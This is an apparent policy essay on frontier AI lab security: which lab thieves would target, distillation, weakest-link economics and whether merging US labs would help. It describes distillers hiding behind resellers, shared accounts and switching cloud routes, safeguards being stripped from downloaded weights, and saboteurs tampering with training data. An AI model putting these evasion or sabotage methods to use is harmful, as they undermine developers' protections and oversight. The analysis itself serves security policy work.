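Google's rise in the autumn of 2026 shows how fast a lab that is behind can catch up. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Google seventh among the labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), Moonshot and Z.ai. On 27 October, Google's best model scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, against 58 for Anthropic's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 17 November, Google had a model that scored 60, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a better one (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The September ranking used different tests, but that change does not explain the ten-point rise between 27 October and 17 November.

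No lab can rebuild its security in three weeks. If a regulator had set Google's security requirements to suit its October model, its much more valuable November model would have been underprotected. This weakens the case for holding labs behind the leader to lower standards, because a standard has to suit the model a lab will have by the time its defences are ready.

The best target also depends on what the thief wants to do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A thief who wanted help writing attack software might therefore choose a different lab from one who wanted help with mathematics.

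Outsiders know much less about how likely each lab is to be robbed. The reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which gives no reason to think that either is much easier to rob than the other. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders and the most skilled state attackers also covers Google, Meta and xAI, but it doesn't rank them. Thiergart's informal estimate in 2025 that a few labs may be ahead of the rest suggests that there are real differences.

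Published commitments are a poor substitute for such ratings. Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 standard excluded but kept the same label, so even one company's commitments from different years can be hard to compare. Visible measures, such as Meta's closed building for its Superintelligence Lab, show effort, but nobody can turn them into a probability of theft. The Chinese labs that publish their weights have less reason to guard finished models, though they may still guard their methods and unreleased models.

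An attacker can judge which lab is least protected better than an outside analyst can, by probing each lab's networks and staff before committing to an operation. A lab can therefore be the least protected without its rivals or the government knowing.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one. A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the best model the attacker already has or can download. If that model is worth f, the expected gain is

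p × (v − f), or zero if f is larger than v.

Applying this to the three invented labs gives the following expected gains.

| Value of the best free model | Leader | Follower | Laggard | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 | 9 | Follower |
| 40 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Follower |
| 55 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 | Leader |

As free models improve, the laggard's model stops being worth stealing, and then the leader becomes a better target than the follower. In this example, the attacker switches from the follower to the leader when the free model is worth 52. Free models weaken the weakest-lab claim because they lead attackers to pass over the labs with the least valuable models.

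In June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which scored as well in Epoch AI's table as Alibaba's unpublished Qwen3.7-Max and better than xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta. By this measure, a thief would have gained almost nothing from stealing the Alibaba or xAI model, but might still have found a better model inside those companies' networks that was not yet on sale.

The same calculation can be applied to Google using the autumn scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, but the company had not yet published its weights. Once it did, Google's October model would be worth 4 points to a thief and Anthropic's 12, so the thief would prefer Google only if the chance of success there was more than three times as high. Google's November model would be worth 14 points and OpenAI's, which scored 62, would be worth 16. The thief would then prefer Google if the chance of success there was only about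 14% higher. Index points are a crude measure of usefulness, but the change is large.

Estimates of how far free models trail the best closed ones vary. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag since January 2026 has been four months, or eight points. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests or hidden answers in October, the gap it measured grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public scores may overstate how capable free models are and understate what an attacker would gain by stealing a closed one.

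The lag also depends on the skill. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the general index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it did far worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best US models used about 20 of them to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. A criminal group that wanted an automated hacker would still have had a strong reason to steal an American model.

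Open-weight models seem to trail the frontier in hacking ability by roughly half a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. An October finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. If these lags persist, an attacker who steals the best model gains several months over one who waits for a free equivalent. Many criminals could wait that long, unlike a state racing to build the most capable AI.

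The free models make theft less rewarding, but only because they give everyone much of what a thief would want. AISI warns that users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights and no one can recall the copies. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Epoch AI reports that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

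A merger of American labs would not remove this danger, because the Chinese companies would still be free to publish their weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, free models would soon fall further behind, and attackers would again have reason to steal from the weaker American labs.

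### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to answer the same way. Companies do this to their own models to make cheaper versions. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example and noted that academics also use the technique.

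OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies in early 2026 of violating their terms of use by distilling their models, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

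The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory in September. The three US agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

According to the advisory, the companies hide who is asking. They buy access through resellers known as transfer stations, share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread their questions over several cloud providers. If a lab blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

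The advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The general accusation doesn't depend on those dates, and the labs had already made it themselves. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so if this is true, Moonshot collected and used the data in just over five weeks.

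Distillation is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens cost $40,000 and ten billion cost $400,000, or about half a percent of RAND's figure for training GPT-4. The distiller must still pay for the questions and for training its own model. A billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes of text, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights. Caps on outgoing data, shielded rooms and two-person rules don't help against distillation, because the distiller collects outputs that the lab sells to its customers.

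Distilling a model does not produce an exact copy, as stealing its weights would. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the allegation that Moonshot distilled it. But Moonshot may have put less effort into the model's hacking ability. Or the safeguards on the public versions of American models may have kept the relevant answers from distillers, since government testers had to switch those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. If so, the safeguards protect the most dangerous abilities of a lab's models from being copied as well as from direct misuse.

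The weakest-lab claim fits distillation better than it fits the theft of weights. Several labs sell models of similar quality, a distiller can query all of them at once, and a distiller that is caught usually loses only an account. If four labs block a reseller and the fifth does not, the distiller can still get answers from a frontier model. It can also copy the strongest skill of each lab's model, which the agencies say the Chinese companies try to do.

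A single project that sold access to its best model would face the same resellers and shared accounts. But it could see all the questions sent to American frontier models, so it might notice a pattern that no separate lab could detect. The agencies want labs, cloud providers and resellers to get a similar view by sharing what they know. They also recommend slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a single project did this to an honest customer by mistake, the customer would have no other American frontier lab to turn to.

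Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten China's AI labs. The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the best model. A single project could do this more easily than competing labs because no domestic rival would take its customers. It would still lose the revenue, and might lose foreign customers to Chinese companies. But withholding the model would prevent its distillation and let the project keep it on the kind of isolated network that SL5 requires.

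Withholding the model would also make its weights more valuable to a thief. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, as the agencies say, their models, including the free ones, would improve more slowly. They would fall further behind the project's model, and stealing the weights would become one of the few ways to catch up.

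## What each lab will choose to spend when security is shared

If a thief can get much the same model from any of several labs, a careful lab gains less from its precautions when another lab is careless. Each lab sets its security budget without controlling, or even seeing, what the others do. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1980s. In their models, labs sometimes spend too little, but the reasons vary, and a merger would address only some of them.

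### Lowest, highest and total contributions

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways a shared benefit can depend on individual contributions. It can equal their sum, the lowest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the highest (a best-shot good).

Hirshleifer's main example of a weakest-link good is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so making any other dyke higher doesn't help. AI security can follow any of the three rules. The security of labs' model weights is a weakest-link good if any lab's model would serve a thief equally well. Reports of attempted break-ins are closer to a sum, because each one adds to what all the labs know. A design for a tamper-proof chip module is a best-shot good if every lab may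 use it, since only the best design matters.

People often free-ride on shared goods, letting others provide them. Hirshleifer found that this problem is milder for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on total contributions, and worse for best-shot goods. An islander who builds a low dyke, for example, can't rely on the neighbours' high ones. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn and found the predicted pattern. Labs may therefore be more tempted to neglect research that all of them could use than to neglect their own security.

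In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer systems that several people maintain. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works, and each unit of effort has a cost of cᵢ. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, only the person with the highest vᵢ/cᵢ does any work. In the weakest-link case, the effort of the person with the lowest vᵢ/cᵢ determines how reliable the system is, because nobody gains by working harder than that person.

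Suppose that x units of effort by every lab leave a chance e⁻ˣ that a thief gets a model. A lab that considered only its own costs and losses would add effort until that chance fell to c/v, where c is its cost per unit of effort and v is its loss from a theft. If effort costs 1 per unit and a theft would cost four of five labs 20 each, those four would each want to reduce the risk to 5%. If the fifth lab would lose only 5, it stops at 20%, and the others have no reason to go further. The best level of risk for the five labs together is 5/85, or about 6%, because each unit of effort costs them 5 in total and a theft costs them 85.

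In Varian's model, adding labs does not reduce security if they all have the same costs and benefits. If their costs differ, each additional lab may have higher costs than any of the others and so lower security for everyone. A merger would therefore help most when one lab cares much less about theft than the rest, or would have to spend much more to protect itself.

### The weakest-link game

Even identical labs can end up with poor security. Suppose that each lab chooses a level from 1 to 5 and earns

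2 × (lowest level) − (own level).

A lab gains 2 for each level of security that all the labs reach and pays 1 for each level it chooses for itself. The table shows one lab's net gain when the others have all chosen the same level.

| Own level | Others at level 2 | Others at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 |

The lab does best by matching the others. Going higher means spending more for no gain, and for each level it drops below them, it saves 1 but loses 2. Any level shared by all five labs is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no lab can do better by changing its own level alone. All five would prefer level 5, where each earns 5, but if they are all at level 2, they can stay there indefinitely.

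Moving up is a gamble on the others. Suppose that each other lab will choose a high level with probability r, independently, and a low level otherwise. If there are n labs, the high level is the better bet only if

rⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2.

With two labs, each must be more than 50% confident in the other. With five, each must be more than 84% confident in each of the others, and with fifteen, more than 95%. Merging five labs into one would remove the need to rely on other labs, while merging them into two would lower the required confidence from 84% to 50%.

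The order in which labs choose also matters. Varian showed that if one lab chooses first and the other can see its choice, both end up at the highest level of spending that suits them both. The first lab knows that the second will match it, so it has no reason to start low. This requires the second lab to see the first's security, but AI labs keep most of their security secret.

### What people do in experiments

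The best-known test is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own, plus 60 cents, according to *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). This is the weakest-link game above, with seven levels and a fixed bonus. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

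The students played for ten rounds and learned the lowest number after each. Their first choices varied widely, but in the tenth round 72% chose 1. The researchers then made high numbers free, and within five rounds 96% were choosing 7. When high numbers cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students understood how to earn more but did not trust 13 or more other people to take the same risk.

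Pairs did much better. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest number within seven rounds. Choices showed no clear trend when students changed partners every round, so the fixed pairs succeeded partly because each player could learn to trust a particular partner.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with results from later experiments that used similar games. The table shows the lowest number in each group after five rounds.

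| Group size | Groups | Lowest number was 7 (best) | Lowest number was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline happens between two and six players, which is about the range that matters for frontier labs. Going from five labs to three might help less than going from three to two. However, the samples are small, and the players were students risking a few dollars.

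Weber also found a way to get large groups to cooperate. In groups that started with 12 people, the lowest number fell to 1. Weber started other groups with two people and slowly added newcomers who had seen the earlier results. Several of these groups reached 12 members with a lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. When the newcomers did not know the group's history, every group failed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be two leading labs that reach a high level of security and prove it to each lab that later catches up.

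Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Players did better when they could talk beforehand, see one another's choices, play more rounds or pay less for high effort. Weber was less confident that talking helps, and cited experiments in which large groups still struggled after communicating. In the experiment in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups offered economies of scale. Most communities ended up with large groups that cooperated well.

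AI labs have some of these advantages, since there are few of them, they can talk, and they deal with one another for years. But the students knew the lowest number after every round, whereas a lab may not learn that a rival's security is poor until after a theft, if at all. The students also had identical incentives and were not competing for customers.

### Interdependent security

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies a choice with only two options, to invest in protection or not. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening stops bombs in bags checked in by the airline's own passengers, but a bomb can also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either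 airport.

The same model can describe two AI labs. A lab that doesn't invest in security has a probability p of having its own AI model stolen. If the other lab doesn't invest, there is a probability q that a theft there harms the first lab, for example by giving a foreign competitor an equally good AI model. Either theft causes the lab a loss of L, and a second theft adds no further loss. Investing costs c and removes the risk of a theft from the lab itself, but not the risk from the other lab.

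With p = q = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 18, the lab's expected costs are:

| | Other lab invests | Other lab does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| This lab invests | 18 | 38 |
| This lab does not invest | 20 | 36 |

Investing saves a lab a net 2 if the other lab also invests, but costs it a net 2 if the other does not. Both labs investing and neither investing are therefore stable outcomes, although each lab pays 18 if both invest and 36 if neither does.

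A lab whose rival has invested will invest if c is below pL, which is 20 here. If its rival has not invested, it will invest only if c is below pL(1 − q), which is 16. Protection is worth less in that case because a theft from the rival might cause the same loss anyway. The problem arises only when c is between 16 and 20. Below 16, each lab invests whatever the other does, and above 20, neither invests.

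More labs can make the problem worse. Kunreuther and Heal compared airlines with computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. A bomb explodes only once, so adding airlines spreads the danger among them. A stolen model resembles the infection more closely, because one theft can hurt every lab. If k other labs have not invested, the threshold becomes

pL(1 − q)ᵏ.

| Other labs that have not invested | Most that a lab will pay |
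|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 |

If protection costs 15 and none of five labs has it, no lab will invest alone. But if something persuades three of them to invest, each of the other two has only one unprotected rival and is willing to pay up to 16, so they invest too, and then no lab wants to stop. If only two are persuaded, the other three still won't invest. Heal and Kunreuther later worked out the conditions for this kind of tipping among people or firms that differ from one another. Because of tipping, a government or customer with influence over some of the labs might not need to persuade them all.

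### Where the theory does not fit AI labs

Labs have reasons to protect themselves even when their rivals do not. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* makes a similar objection to the story of the dykes. An islander can build a wall around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour, and stay dry however low the neighbour's dyke is. A careless rival likewise cannot expose a lab's unpublished methods or customer data. If the lab has the best model, that model also keeps some of its value after a thief steals a worse one from another lab.

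Separate walls still waste effort. In Brooks's example, two people each own half of a square island. The first owner walls off their half, which takes the length of three sides of the square. The neighbour can use the dividing wall and needs only two more sides. That makes five in total, while a shared wall around the coast would take four. Brooks concluded that this saving is separate from the benefit of solving the coordination problem. Merging labs could likewise save on fixed costs, even if every lab would have protected itself well on its own.

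A thief who can choose between targets can also give labs a stronger reason to spend. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks one house at random from a street. With five unprotected houses, each has a 20% chance of a break-in. If one owner puts up a visible alarm, the burglar avoids that house, and the chance for each of the others rises to 25%. After three more alarms, the last house is certain to be the target. Each alarm makes the next one more worthwhile by pushing the burglar towards the unprotected houses. An airline that screens luggage also encourages other airlines to screen, but it does so by making them safer.

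Both effects can apply to the same lab. If a theft mainly hurts the lab that is robbed, labs may compete to be hard targets, because visible security sends the thief to a rival. If the main loss is that China or a criminal group gets a frontier model, diverting the thief achieves little when the rival's model is just as good. Losing customer data is mostly the first kind of loss, and losing a technological lead is mostly the second.

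Labs also differ in what they would lose from a security breach. A company about to sell shares may fear the publicity, while a lab that publishes its weights has no finished model to guard. These hidden differences make the weakest-link problem harder to solve by agreement, because the lab with the least to lose may prefer less security than the others want.

### Harm to outsiders and competition between labs

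Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies will invest less in security than society would want. The first is that much of the harm falls on other people. If a foreign state plants a hidden backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Suppose that a theft would cost a lab 100 and everyone else 400. Removing a 20% risk of theft is worth 100 to society, but the lab will pay no more than 20 for it. This gap remains even if all the labs are identical and trust one another. A private company running a single project would still have this gap, but a smaller one, because it would count the losses that now fall on other labs.

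Making labs pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap in principle. In the two-lab example, a lab that had to compensate its rival for a theft would invest at any cost below (p + q)L, or 40. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bag. Proving which lab a foreign company stole from could be harder, because several labs might have similar models and methods.

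Nevo's other reason is that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Suppose, in the earlier example where protection costs 18, that a lab which invests alone also loses business worth 6 to its rival. If the other lab invests, this lab pays 18 if it invests and 20 − 6 = 14 if it doesn't. If the other lab doesn't invest, this lab pays 38 + 6 = 44 if it invests and 36 if it doesn't. It is now better off without protection in both cases, so both labs go without and pay 36 each, twice what they would pay if both invested.

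Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version, each lab would invest once it trusted the other to invest, but here each lab gains by breaking the agreement even if it trusts the other to keep it. In this example, any advantage above 2 turns the earlier version into this one. The evidence that security slows research suggests that the advantage is real, but nobody has published an estimate of it that could be compared with the losses from theft. If the advantage is large, the labs need a rule that someone enforces, and the success of cooperative groups in experiments is weak evidence of how the labs would behave.

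### What labs say their security depends on

Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem" and argued that one developer's measures are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

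The argument about reduced value also appears in the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes the safety and security of frontier models as "a global public good". An outside reviewer welcomed that version's "heightened Security Level 2+ standard" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The standard is an improvement on the 2025 plans that Nevo criticised. Under those plans, Google DeepMind would have applied only SL2 protection to a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. But even a strengthened SL2 is aimed at much weaker attackers than the states that supporters of a single project worry about.

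Google DeepMind's argument is strongest when a thief could get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. When Google has a model that its rivals can't match, most of the benefit of protecting it doesn't depend on what they do. A promise that depends on what other labs do also does little to start cooperation, because if every lab promises to match the rest, they can all keep their promises without improving their security.

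Anthropic's February 2026 policy separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Whatever competitors do, Anthropic will apply at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, to models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends that developers of more capable models provide a "strong argument" that these models do not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote this standard but doesn't commit to meeting it if other developers don't. GovAI notes that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

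Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a section of recommendations for the industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The unconditional part matters more for the coordination problem, because rivals know that Anthropic intends to maintain at least ASL-3 security. But ASL-3 is not meant to stop the most capable states. Protection against them is the most expensive and the most likely to slow research, so the theory suggests a lab would wait for others before adopting it.

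Nearly all the large developers now have some policy on securing model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 11 companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. These policies don't necessarily require the same level of security, though. In 2025 Nevo found that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

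### A single project with a foreign rival

A merger would remove the coordination problem between the labs it combined. One leadership would choose one level of security and bear the losses that now fall on different companies. It would also have no domestic competitor to overtake it, which could be a large advantage. New models now overtake the leader so quickly that a leading lab that accepted a three-month delay for security would probably lose first place.

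A merged project could still have some of this problem. Kunreuther and Heal apply their model to firms with several divisions, any of which can ruin the whole company. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed largely because of its Houston branch, and the bank Barings, which a single trader in Singapore destroyed. A division that expects others to take risks has less reason to be careful. If five former labs kept their own managers and deadlines within a merged project, each might still hope that the others would do the slow security work. The project's leaders could inspect all five and replace a careless manager, which no lab can do to a rival, but this would help only if they used that power.

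The race with a foreign rival would continue too. Suppose a project is nine months ahead of China, strong security would slow it by three months, and a theft would wipe out its lead. If the chance of theft is 60% without strong security and 20% with it, the project can expect to keep 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 months of its lead without the security and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months with it, so the security is worth the delay. If the lead is only four months, the project can expect to keep 1.6 months without the security and 0.8 with it, so it would do better to go without the security.

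The two choices are equally good when the lead is six months. These numbers are invented, but real estimates put the best free models, most of them Chinese, about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A single project might therefore skimp on security for the same reason as a competing lab, especially if its leaders thought China was close behind. But it would have a stronger reason not to skimp than a lab whose main rivals are American, because a theft by China would directly help the competitor it most wanted to beat.

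How much the project would have to spend also depends on how much its rival would spend on attacking it. Varian extended the model to one defender and one attacker, and compared the ratio of each side's cost per unit of effort to what it has at stake. If the project pays 1 per unit and would lose 100 from a theft, its ratio is 0.01. An attacker that also pays 1 but would gain only 50 has a ratio of 0.02. The attacker gives up, and the project spends just enough to keep it out. If the attacker would gain 200, its ratio falls to 0.005, and the project has to spend as much as it can while the attacks continue. Merging the labs would raise the stakes for both sides, so by this reasoning a merger would make defence easier only if it increased the project's potential loss by a larger factor than the attacker's potential gain, or made each unit of defence cheaper.

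## How attackers respond to one larger target

Merging the labs would change both the defences attackers face and what they could gain by breaching them. Critics expect a single project to provoke heavier attacks than separate labs do, perhaps before its defences are ready. More determined attackers could then cancel out the benefit of better protection.

### Why a merger might provoke attacks

A merged project would have more chips and researchers than any one lab, so it would probably build more capable models, which are worth more to a thief. A reader of Forethought's note replied that a model's appeal to thieves should depend on how capable it is, not on who built it, and that a merged project would guard an equally capable model better.

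If the US government took the drastic step of merging the country's AI labs, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that AGI matters above everything else and that the United States means to dominate. They might then try harder to steal a model than if a private company had built the same one. A merger meant to make AI safer might alarm them less than one meant to beat China, but a merger meant to beat China seems more likely.

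The NSA sent part of this signal on 2 December 2026, when it warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. Every foreign intelligence service now knows that the labs have secrets worth stealing. China would still learn something about American intentions from a merger, but it would learn less about the value of AI than it would have in 2024, when Hadshar and Davidson raised the objection.

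Attackers may sabotage a project as well as steal from it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that rivals would sabotage a US project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Satellites could easily spot the desert compound where the project would be based. Insiders could tamper with its training data, hackers could quietly spoil its training runs, and a state could attack its data centres with missiles as a last resort. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

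Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project that seeks a lasting monopoly on power. By their reasoning, a private lab close to that goal would provoke a similar response, and a merged project with more modest aims might not.

### A contest between attack and defence

A simple formula from the economics of conflict shows how much heavier the attacks would have to be. If the attacker puts in effort a and the defender puts in effort d, the attack succeeds with probability

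a / (a + d).

Suppose the defenders have 100 units of effort in all and the attacker has 50. Against one project, the attacker succeeds with probability 50/150, or 33%. If the defenders' effort is split equally among five labs, each has 20 units, and an attacker who concentrates on one succeeds with probability 50/70, or 71%. The attacker's effort would have to grow fivefold, to 250 units, before the advantage of merging disappeared, because 250/350 is also 71%.

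An attacker who needs only one lab's model can do even better by spreading the attack across all five labs. Using 10 units against each gives a 10/30, or 33%, chance of success at each lab and a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, chance of stealing from at least one. To have the same chance against the merged project, the attacker would need about thirteen times as many units in total.

The same formula can show how hard an attacker would choose to try. If success is worth V, in the same units as effort, the attacker's expected profit is

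V × a / (a + d) − a,

which is highest when a = √(Vd) − d. An attacker who chooses to spend 50 on a lab with 20 units of defence must value its model at 245. The table shows what this attacker would do after a merger, depending on how much more the project's model is worth than the lab's.

| Value of the project's model, compared with one lab's | Attack effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 57 | 36% |
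| Twice as much | 121 | 55% |
| Three times as much | 171 | 63% |
| Five times as much | 250 | 71% |

Critics are right that a more valuable target draws a heavier attack. But merging five labs would draw an attack five times as heavy only if there were five times as much value to steal. That seems unlikely for model weights, since the leading labs' models are close in ability. It is more plausible for algorithmic insights, because a thief inside the merged project might get five labs' methods at once.

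The early months could be worse than the table suggests. Suppose news of the merger doubles the attack to 100 while only 40 of the project's 100 units of defence are working. The attacker's chance is then 100/140, or 71%, the same as against one of the separate labs. The government could shorten this period by preparing secure buildings and vetting staff before moving the labs' models.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

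The calculation treats a theft from any lab as equally bad. If each lab instead has different secrets worth 20, and the merged project has all of them, merging no longer helps. An attacker who spreads 50 units evenly over the labs steals secrets worth 33 on average, the same as they would from the merged project. Merging would then be harmful if it led to any increase in the attack.

Sabotage can reverse the result more sharply. A rival that wants to stop all American frontier development has to disable every lab. If it uses 10 units against each of the five, its chance of success is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, compared with 33% against a single project. Stopping only the leading lab would be much easier, and a merged project could protect itself by spreading its work over several sites. Still, when labs are separate, the others can continue if one is sabotaged, but they provide no such backup against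 theft.

The formula also assumes that each unit of defence protects only one lab. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compares this case with one in which a defender can also pay for intelligence or border defence that protects every site. Suppose 60 of the 100 units protect every lab and the labs divide the other 40. Each lab then has 68 units of defence, and an attack of 50 on one lab succeeds 42% of the time instead of 71%. The merged project loses its advantage if the attack on it grows by only about half, to 74.

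The contest may also be less random than the formula implies. If the stronger side always won, an attack of 50 units would beat a lab with 20 and fail against a project with 100. The attack would only have to double, rather than grow fivefold, to get through.

### When hardening one target moves the attack to another

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) studied an attacker who sees how well each of several targets is defended and attacks the one with the highest expected gain. The defender does not know exactly how the attacker values each target. As with Kunreuther and Heal's burglar alarms, protecting one target diverts attacks to the others. A target can therefore be "too secure" if its defences push the attacker towards something the defender values more.

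Bier gives the example of a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than 100 storeys. If terrorists switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the country gains very little. Strong protection at the leading AI lab could have the same weakness if the second-best lab's model is nearly as good.

In Bier's model, separate owners each spend partly to push the attacker towards somebody else, so together they spend too much. A central decision-maker would spend less and accept a higher chance of a successful attack, but the total cost of defence and losses would be lower. This differs from the weakest-link games, in which labs spend too little, because in Bier's model only the robbed owner bears the loss.

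These results favour having a single authority control defence spending, which a government could provide without merging the labs. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), a formal version of the argument, also finds that a defender does better by making its defences public, because the attacker can then see which targets to avoid. The model can't test the provocation objection because it fixes the attacker's values, so stronger defences never lead the attacker to think a target is more valuable.

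*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a defender who moves first should divide a limited budget to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Under the contest formula, suppose two labs have models worth 100 and 60 to an attacker with 50 units of effort, and 100 units are available for defence. If each lab gets 50, the attacker targets the more valuable model and can expect to gain 50. If the lab with that model gets 75 and the other gets 25, the attacker can expect to gain only 40 from either. A merged project with all 100 units would reduce the expected gain to 33 if its model were worth 100, but raise it to 53 if the two labs' secrets together were worth 160.

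Central control may help more in practice than in theory. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012) tests a game in which an attacker chooses between two targets after seeing their defences. In theory, separate defenders try to outspend each other, while allies spend less and suffer more successful attacks. In the laboratory, allies earned more than separate defenders, as predicted, but suffered fewer successful attacks.

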